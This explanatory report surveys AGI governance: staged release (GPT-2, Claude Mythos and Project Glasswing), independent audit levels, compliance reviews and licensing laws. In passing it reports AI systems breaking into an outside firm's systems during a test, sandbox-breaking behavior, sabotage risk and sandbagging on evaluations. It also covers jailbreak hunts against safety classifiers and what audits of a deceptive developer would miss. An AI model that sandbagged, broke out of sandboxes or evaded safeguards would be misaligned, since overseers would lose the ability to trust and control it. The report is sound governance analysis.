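# Procedural requirements for developing AGI safely: staged release, independent audits and licensing

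## What procedural requirements are and where they apply in a model's life

Procedural requirements for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are steps a developer must take, or permissions it must obtain, before it trains, uses or releases a very capable AI model. The most common proposals are staged release, independent audits and licensing. Under staged release, a developer gradually gives more people access to a model or loosens the limits on its use, and reviews the results between stages. In an audit, outsiders use non-public information to check the developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. Under licensing, a firm needs government permission to train, use or release a model, and the government can refuse or revoke that permission.

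AGI is a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though exact definitions differ. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) refer to "a wide range of cognitive tasks" and admit that this is vague, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Neither definition includes a test that a regulator could run, and there may be no particular day on which AGI arrives. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems.

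Most proposals therefore apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest existing capability. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have capabilities that severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They chose "could" because many of the steps they propose come before anyone knows what the model can do. They leave out narrow systems, such as a model built only to find toxic molecules, which they think more targeted rules should cover. They concede that their definition is not yet precise enough for a statute.

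### Rules about steps and rules about outcomes

A city imposes a procedural requirement when it makes a restaurant pass a kitchen inspection before opening. It can also let the restaurant open and rely on liability, a rule about outcomes, which lets diners sue if they get sick.

Liability lets the firm, which usually knows its product best, choose its own precautions, so the government does not have to work out beforehand which ones are worth having. But it works only if a victim can trace the harm to its source and the defendant can pay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to guard against a catastrophe that would cost many times that. Procedural rules apply before the harm, but a developer can complete every required step and still release a dangerous model if the steps were the wrong ones.

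The two kinds of rule also interfere with each other. Courts that judge negligence look at what precautions a firm took, so a required audit can affect a lawsuit. Participants at a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey said a plaintiff could use a lab's disclosure of a risk against the lab, and listed this as an obstacle to good practice.

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for acting before harm occurs: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. They want rules during development, at deployment and afterwards because these problems arise at different times.

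### The stages of a model's life

| Stage | What the developer does | What a rule can require |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Settles the model's size, data and computing budget | Registration with government, a risk assessment, outside review, a license to train |
| Training | Runs the computation, saving intermediate versions called checkpoints | Security and containment, tests at set points, a duty to stop |
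| Evaluation | Tests what the model can do and tends to do | Tests by outsiders, an audit of the developer's own tests |
| Internal deployment | Lets staff use the model, including for AI research | A minimum testing period, monitoring, an audit |
| Limited release | Opens the model, or its riskier functions, to vetted users ("trusted access") | Criteria for access, a review before access widens |
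| General release | Offers the model to the public through an app or a programming interface | A license to release, incident reports, power to order withdrawal |
| Open weights | Publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download | Proof of safety or a license before publication |

In practice the stages overlap. Developers test checkpoints while training continues, and staff may be using one version while the next is still being trained. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process more coarsely into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

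Early debate focused on release, but several proposals from late 2026 apply well before it. In its September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewarded attempts at tasks. OpenAI wants this documentation to grow eventually into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

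*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before internal deployment. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact set of weights. Staff could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to as many as 90, with an exception for emergencies. The developer could keep training in the meantime. annawang considered blocking this too but decided against it, partly because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

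Publishing a model's weights is the first stage of release that the developer cannot undo. A company can switch off an app or cut off a customer, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Any check on open weights therefore has to come before publication.

### Safety frameworks and compute thresholds

Any such rule needs a trigger that determines which models it covers. The two main candidates are what a model can do and how much computation went into it.

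Capability triggers come mostly from safety frameworks, the rules that developers publish about which capabilities call for which safeguards, or for a halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches "High" in a risk area needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

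OpenAI first applied the Critical label in September 2026, to its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and chained them together, so that merely opening a file in the browser let the model run commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Some of the delay came from an earlier two-week pause in certain training runs, which followed a cybersecurity test in which agents broke into the systems of an outside firm, Hugging Face. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then to a wider circle of defenders. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also secured internal use of the model, including with an alignment evaluation that could block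 that use. It released Astra to the public on September 3, two days after announcing that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

The framework changed what OpenAI did, which is some evidence that such documents matter, but it left every decision inside the company. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

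State law has begun to build on company frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's Senate Bill 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain power to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

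A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. California's law, as enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at a tenth of that, 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, all of them active, that trains on 17 trillion tokens comes out at

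6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

just over California's line.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so a rule that applies at the planning stage has to rely on a proxy. Anderljung and colleagues suggested compute only as a first filter, since better data or algorithms can produce leading performance without the most compute. OpenAI now uses both compute and capability triggers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that the California and EU laws define, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

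### What OpenAI and the experts proposed in 2023

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a short statement from early 2023, contains many of these ideas. The company wanted to deploy increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, arguing that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and leaves fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". It said it would significantly change its plans if deployment came to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race.

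OpenAI was firmest about audits, which it thought developers like itself should submit to before releasing new systems. It was more tentative about training, saying that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training starts, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase computing power. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and it thought major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. It did not propose that governments should be able to refuse permission. Later in 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, raised that possibility as one option among several, in the form of a license to deploy frontier models and potentially one to develop them. OpenAI has since called for mandatory national rules, with common testing and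 independent assessment, and has urged Congress to pass one of the bills now being developed there.

The 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues is the usual evidence that experts support such measures. The team from the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 people and received 51 responses between April 26 and May 8, a response rate of 55.4%. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs should" do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Ninety-eight percent agreed, somewhat or strongly, that labs should assess risks before deploying powerful models, and the same share agreed that labs should commission third-party audits of them. Other procedures received less support, but their average ratings were still positive.

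| AGI labs should... | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party model audits before deployment | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Assess risks before training | 1.6 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 1.3 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.1 |
| Treat internal deployment much like external deployment | 1.0 |
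| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 |

Two of the three lowest-scoring statements in this table involve telling a government something in advance. Respondents had no general objection to informing governments, since they gave a score of 1.7 to reporting accidents and near misses after the fact. Notifying a government before deployment averaged 0.5 among lab employees and 1.5 among academics, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

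The 98% figure can easily be taken to show more agreement than it does. The statement on audits had the lab commissioning the audit, and it didn't specify who the auditor would be, what the auditor could see or what would follow from a bad result. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording raised agreement. None of the 50 statements mentioned licensing, and the survey covered what labs should do, not what the law should force them to do, so someone who opposes all regulation of AI could have agreed with most of the list.

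The choice of respondents also limits what the survey can show. Twenty-five of them worked at AGI labs, and of the 33 who let the team publish their names, 11 were at Google DeepMind. The team picked people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged a likely bias towards experts it already knew. It did not seek out safety engineers or specialists from aviation and nuclear power, whom it recommended for future surveys, and it did not poll the public. The survey is good evidence of what a small field believed in the spring of 2023, but weak evidence on whether the procedures work.

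### Five positions and what divides them

Supporters of staged release think that real use exposes problems that laboratory tests miss, and that starting with a small release limits the damage. Supporters of independent audits want someone other than the developer to check its claims. Supporters of licensing argue that an auditor can only report a problem, so a public authority must be able to stop the developer. These three positions are compatible, since a license could require both an audit and a staged release. Others prefer that governments review models by agreement with developers, without a licensing law. In the United States, the reviewer is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Still others oppose any requirement to get permission in advance. They expect such a requirement to cause delays and protect incumbents, and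 would rather punish harm after it occurs.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If no test can show that a model is safe enough, a licensing office has little basis for a decision, though the lack of evidence may also be a reason to hold the model back. Drug approval, aircraft certification and nuclear licensing provide decades of evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of requiring prior permission, provided that AI resembles those industries closely enough. Auditors and regulators need expertise that is found mostly in the companies they would check, and auditors may depend on those companies for their fees. A developer that uses its strongest models internally for months may already have run the largest risks before anyone reviews a release. A national rule binds only the firms within its jurisdiction, while foreign developers keep working and anyone can download open weights.

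## The case for releasing models in stages

No developer can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so supporters of staged release want developers to find and fix problems while the model still has few users, much as drug trials start with a few dozen volunteers.

Suppose, for illustration, that each day one user in 10,000 runs into a harmful failure, and that the developer needs five days to fix the problem after noticing it. Over those five days, a release to 1,000 users would lead to an average of 0.5 incidents, compared with 50,000 for a release to 100 million users. The damage would be smaller still if the developer could switch the model off at once, so supporters of staged release want early users to access the model through the developer's own servers.

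A slow release also gives everyone else time to prepare. OpenAI made this argument about society as a whole in 2023, but it is more concrete in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the attackers who exploit them, and supporters of staged release want the fixers to have it first.

### What happens between the stages

A model usually goes from internal use to trusted access to general release. While only staff use the model, the developer tests it for dangerous capabilities and decides whether to give outsiders access. For trusted access, the developer checks who the applicants are and what they want the model for, then studies how they use it. Before general release, it has to find out whether its safeguards hold when people try to break them, because it will no longer know who its users are. After release, it can loosen safeguards that block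 too much harmless work, or withdraw the model.

The stages can also run at the same time. A developer may sell a restricted version to the public while vetted users work with the same model under fewer restrictions.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It planned to use what it learned from each release when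 deciding about the next.

Four outside research groups studied the model in the meantime. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people fake news stories, hand-picked from the model's most readable output. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found less difference between the two largest versions than between the middle two, which suggested that the last release would add little danger. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 further on extremist writing. The copies quickly began to produce text reflecting that ideology, and an existing detector became much worse at recognizing their output as machine-written.

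OpenAI also built a detector that identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, and it monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring could miss governments and skilled criminals.

OpenAI learned things between stages that bore on its decisions. It is much less clear whether the stages prevented any harm, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much. Students at Brown University also undercut the delay by building and publishing a similar model, partly to show that they could. Studying small versions to predict the dangers of a large one works only if new dangers don't appear suddenly with size, and Anderljung and colleagues worry that they might.

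### Keeping the model on the developer's servers

OpenAI could not take back any size of GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Leading developers now tend to stage access by user and keep the weights to themselves. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general approach, in which people use an AI system under controls the developer sets but never receive the system itself. The developer must restrict what users can do and stop them from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the software. Shevlane thinks this works best in the cloud, because a developer has much less control over software that runs on a user's own machine.

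Structured access covers a range of arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of openness:

- fully closed
- gradual or staged access
- hosted access, for example through a website
- access through the cloud or a programming interface
- downloadable
- fully open

The more open a release is, the more easily outsiders can study and adapt the system, but the less control the developer has over it. More closed releases concentrate power in the developer's hands. A staged release can stop at any level of openness, so people can support staging without wanting every model to end up open.

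### Claude Mythos

The fullest test of these ideas so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, written that day, independent software developer Willison (2026) said the restriction sounded necessary.

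Anthropic first gave access to a group of defenders under the name Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

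| Date in 2026 | Who got access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Launch partners and more than 40 other organizations | Mythos Preview, for defensive security work |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations | Each must first meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| June 9 | The public gets Claude Fable 5; existing partners get Claude Mythos 5 | Same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards |
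| October 6 | Security teams that apply and qualify | Three tiers, with fewer safeguards at the higher ones |
| By November 30 | No general release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse filters |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the members added in June as organizations whose code, if attacked, could lead to catastrophe. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and extended the project to industries such as power, water and healthcare.

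The defenders, about 50 partners, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the May 22 update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By July, the partners' total had reached at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

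Fixing the bugs went more slowly, above all in open-source software, where volunteers often do the work. Anthropic ran its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The harshest count comes from VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities. Its report *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in early November and only 217 fixes. This probably understates what defenders achieved. The ledger appears to cover the open-source scans and leave out what partners fixed in their own products, and VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. VulnCheck also points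 out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442, and doubts that the danger was ever as great as advertised. But one would also expect few attacks if defenders had fixed the vulnerabilities before attackers could use them. Anthropic conceded in October that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### From vetted users to the public

Fable 5 launched nine weeks after the first restricted access, which is less than the 90 days the software industry customarily allows between finding a flaw and disclosing it. A bug that a partner found on the first day could still have been unfixed when the public version arrived. Speed matters because Mythos took only 31 minutes to write a working attack for an already disclosed flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

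The public therefore got a model with most of these abilities blocked. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious and accepted that they would catch some harmless questions.

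The company tested the classifiers before launch. With them switched on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to evade them. In a separate program, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

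Hosted access also made the launch reversible. After the US government issued an export control directive, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it.

In October, Anthropic opened vetted access to any security team that qualifies (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The lowest tier covers defensive work such as responding to break-ins. The middle tier adds authorized attacks on a client's systems, and the highest is for a few organizations that test safety systems. The Hacker News reports that on 50 cyber tasks using Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped all 50 for ordinary users, 46 in the lowest tier and none in the middle tier. Middle-tier users got the same performance as with no safeguards, so safety in that tier depends heavily on Anthropic approving the right people.

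### OpenAI's trusted access program

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals verify their identity online, while companies apply through an OpenAI representative. Those who pass get models that are less likely to refuse security work. They can then seek a higher tier that includes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model. OpenAI gave this model first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. It also gave the model to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute to evaluate.

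OpenAI forbids even trusted users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorization. Its application page for businesses and security practitioners, *Request Daybreak Access*, asks for identification and a professional reason, but states that these checks won't prevent all misuse.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused its new frontier models at the stage before general release. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he writes that the company did so because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause pushed back some launches and is separate from the company's delay in training its next model. Amodei (2026),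 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

This is how staged release is supposed to work. Anthropic reviewed its safeguards, found them too weak for the next step and didn't take it. It had judged its classifiers good enough for Fable 5 in June, but a more capable model needs better ones.

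### Leaks and rivals

A developer can stage a release only while it controls the model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, Solaiman notes, which made the remaining stages pointless. A rival can have the same effect by building and openly releasing an equally capable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

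Supporters mostly accept this and see staging as a way to gain time. Six months' warning is valuable if defenders use it. Slow patching is therefore a bigger problem for the supporters' case than the leaks, because bugs that have been found but not fixed will still be there when the rival model arrives.

### Rare failures and hostile users

A small trial can only find fairly common problems. If a failure happens once in a million sessions and the trial has 100,000 sessions, there is about a 90% chance that nobody sees it. At 100 million sessions a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times a day. This is a reason to widen access in many steps and to keep monitoring after general release. Each larger group can expose failures too rare for the previous one to catch. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

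Vetted users are also the wrong people to test some safeguards, however large the trial. Glasswing partners were defenders who had permission to use the model's hacking abilities. Months of their work provided little evidence of whether the public version's classifiers would stop a criminal, so Anthropic had to test that separately.

General release has taught the company about its classifiers, but mainly about the harmless requests they block. In September it changed its safeguards so that they would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Customers complain when a filter blocks them, but people who get past one have good reason to keep quiet, so general release will tend to reveal overcautious safeguards sooner than weak ones.

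### Who gets in first

Early access also gives companies a commercial advantage. A security vendor with Mythos could find flaws, and sell protection against them, months before a competitor without it. Organizations outside the program stayed exposed to the same flaws without the best tool for finding them. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities, but in June, after the expansion, about 200 organizations had Mythos.

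Developers answer that they choose early users by need and by clear rules. Anthropic looked at how many people an attack would affect, and subsidized some of the use. OpenAI says it relies on objective criteria such as identity checks. Such rules make it harder to favor friends, but the company still writes them and decides who meets them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) suggested letting a neutral "staged release board" choose instead. The board could also pick a wider variety of early users, and so reveal more of the ways people would use a model.

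### The developer as its own judge

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. On June 9, it announced that its safeguards were now strong enough and launched Fable 5. The company may well have finished its testing that week, and it published a lot of evidence. But it made the decision itself, with a large financial stake in the outcome.

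The same problem comes up each time a developer loosens a safeguard. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them so often. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the new Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. Better classifiers can block fewer requests without weakening the safeguards. But a developer under pressure from customers would report the same fall if it had lowered its standards, and outsiders can't tell from the number alone which of these happened.

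Supporters can point to the November pause as proof that a developer will sometimes hold back its own model. Amodei adds that good practice spreads because recruits and customers reward it and competitors then copy it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so it is hard to say how much the pause cost the company. A company that paused once, at a time it chose, might decide differently if a rival were about to overtake it, and Amodei himself now wants a law that includes testing and auditing.

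Early users are poorly placed to act as a check on the developer, because it can cut off their access. Bommasani and colleagues worried that auditors with early access might seem at risk of losing it if they published unflattering results. This was another reason the group wanted a neutral board to control access. They recommended independent audits during the staged release, while the developer can still change the model before most people have it.

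## The case for independent audits

An outside auditor with the right access could find out whether Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests because Anthropic improved its classifiers or because it lowered its standards. The auditor could run the same attacks against the old and new classifiers, confirm that customers get the versions it tested, and publish the result while keeping the attacks secret. Anthropic can't settle the question alone, because publishing every attack that nearly worked would help the people it wants to stop.

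*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public can't check many safety claims for itself, because developers have good reasons to keep the relevant details confidential and most people couldn't interpret them anyway. The public therefore needs experts it trusts to examine those details on its behalf. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers.

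Advocates also think developers are badly placed to judge themselves. A safety team may face pressure to narrow its tests or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. Customers struggle to tell a developer that spends heavily on safety from one that only claims to, so the careful developer pays more and gets little credit.

There is some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found safety problems that developers fixed before release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit. But the developers had volunteered for those tests, and the research on employees comes from outside AI.

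### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation measures something about a model or a company, such as how many hacking tasks the model can complete. Verification establishes whether a particular claim, such as a developer's figure for the computation it used in a training run, is true. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as evaluation and verification by outsiders who have secure access to non-public information.

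Most outside testing falls short of an audit. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They typically tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and developers often updated the model afterwards without inviting them back. One of the few exceptions was a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first real audits, at the lowest of their four levels.

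### Auditing the company as well as the model

Suppose an auditor had tested Fable 5 in June 2026 and found that its safeguards held. That would have told the public little about Mythos 5, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, which Anthropic's partners were using at the time. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: the auditor is right about the part it examined, but people take the finding as a verdict on the whole company. They describe four ways it can happen:

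- The auditor examines the best-behaved model, while the developer also runs research models or special versions for particular customers.
- After the audit, the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that works through many small steps.
- The public product has strong security but the servers that hold the weights don't. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

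The group therefore wants auditors to study a developer's governance and computing hardware as well as its models. An auditor who knows how much computing power a company has and how it was used can ask about any that is unaccounted for, which may have gone into an undisclosed training run. Interviews and decision records show whether staff follow the written rules.

These audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would leave out slower effects on society, such as the loss of skills that people stop practicing. The proposal is mainly about models whose weights stay private.

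Brundage and colleagues want private firms and nonprofits to do most of the auditing, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. The plan depends on keeping auditors independent of the companies that pay them.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent three weeks with a model and one who spent three years inside the company might both report finding no serious problems. To show how much confidence each finding deserves, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

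| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions with safeguards on or off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
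| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, staff interviews | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice, cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting, major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, tampering in the hardware supply chain |
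| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence but still assume nobody is deceiving them. They start trying to catch a company that lies at AAL-3. AAL-4 is partly based on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think this level might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

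They recommend AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon, and they were very unsure of both dates.

### Checking a claim about biological weapons

In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its model "cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon". It bases the claim on a trial in which 80 novices attempted a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Four of the 40 who had the model's help succeeded, compared with three of the 40 who didn't.

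At AAL-1, the auditor has a few weeks. It tests the model with the biology filters on and off, reads the model's written reasoning, and asks unpublished questions about laboratory work. Its specialists try to extract a usable procedure. It also reads the developer's summary of the trial and interviews a few staff. If it finds nothing, it can report that it found no evidence of material help in three weeks of testing. This audit would catch a model that readily gives out dangerous instructions, but could miss an ability that appears only with skilled prompting or further training. The auditor also has to rely on the developer's account of the trial.

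At AAL-2, the auditor has months to rerun a sample of the developer's tests and read the trial's raw logs. Suppose the auditor finds a reference in the logs to another trial that the developer left out of its summary. In that trial, 12 of 40 novices succeeded with the model and three of 40 without it. Across both trials, the success rate was 20% with the model and 7.5% without it, so the developer's claim now looks doubtful.

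The auditor would also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It would compare the statistical behavior of the model it tested with that of the model customers use, and read the release records to learn what the people who approved the launch knew. But if the developer had destroyed all trace of the unfavorable trial, an AAL-2 audit would probably miss it. And neither audit could establish how well success at a harmless task predicts success with a real weapon.

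### How much access the industry wants to give

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) uses a very similar claim about biological weapons as an example. The Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. In its example, outside experts ask whether a developer's laboratory questions test the difficult steps in making a weapon or just general knowledge of biology. They might also check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, or test the model with their own methods. So the industry accepts that outsiders can usefully examine such claims, at least "in appropriate contexts".

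The Forum wants to give auditors much less access, though. It recommends sharing "only the minimum information necessary" and wants to protect training data and model weights, while Brundage and colleagues would give auditors samples of training data at AAL-2 and access to everything at AAL-3. The Forum would let the developer decide when to bring in outsiders and how much they can examine, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the inquiry if something looks wrong.

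In the example, this difference could decide whether anyone finds the missing trial, because an assessor who receives only the minimum needed to check the reported trial has no reason to see records of any other. The Forum's report describes how the Forum's members work and does not argue against deeper audits. It leaves auditing and regulatory compliance out of its scope, and acknowledges that documents show how a developer intended a system to work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

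Homewood and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose compliance reviews, which are narrower than full audits. An outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to such reviews by May 2025. In the lightest version, a big accounting firm reads the developer's governance documents, and the developer announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, accountants and AI specialists also examine internal records and technical systems every year. The developer then publishes a summary and delays some of its plans until it complies in key areas.

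They think a team of accountants and firms that test models would work best, because accountants know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, and the testing firms have the opposite problem. Brundage and colleagues also favor mixed teams, but this adds little support because at least five people, including Brundage and Aidan Homewood, worked on both papers.

A compliance review can't show that a framework is good enough, because a company can fully comply with weak rules. Homewood and colleagues would leave that judgment to a separate "adequacy review".

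### What the law requires

| Law | What it requires of outside assessment |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, but can do it themselves |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories also bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks; no duty to commission an audit |
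| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's; no duty to commission an audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit of compliance with the developer's own framework, from 2028 |

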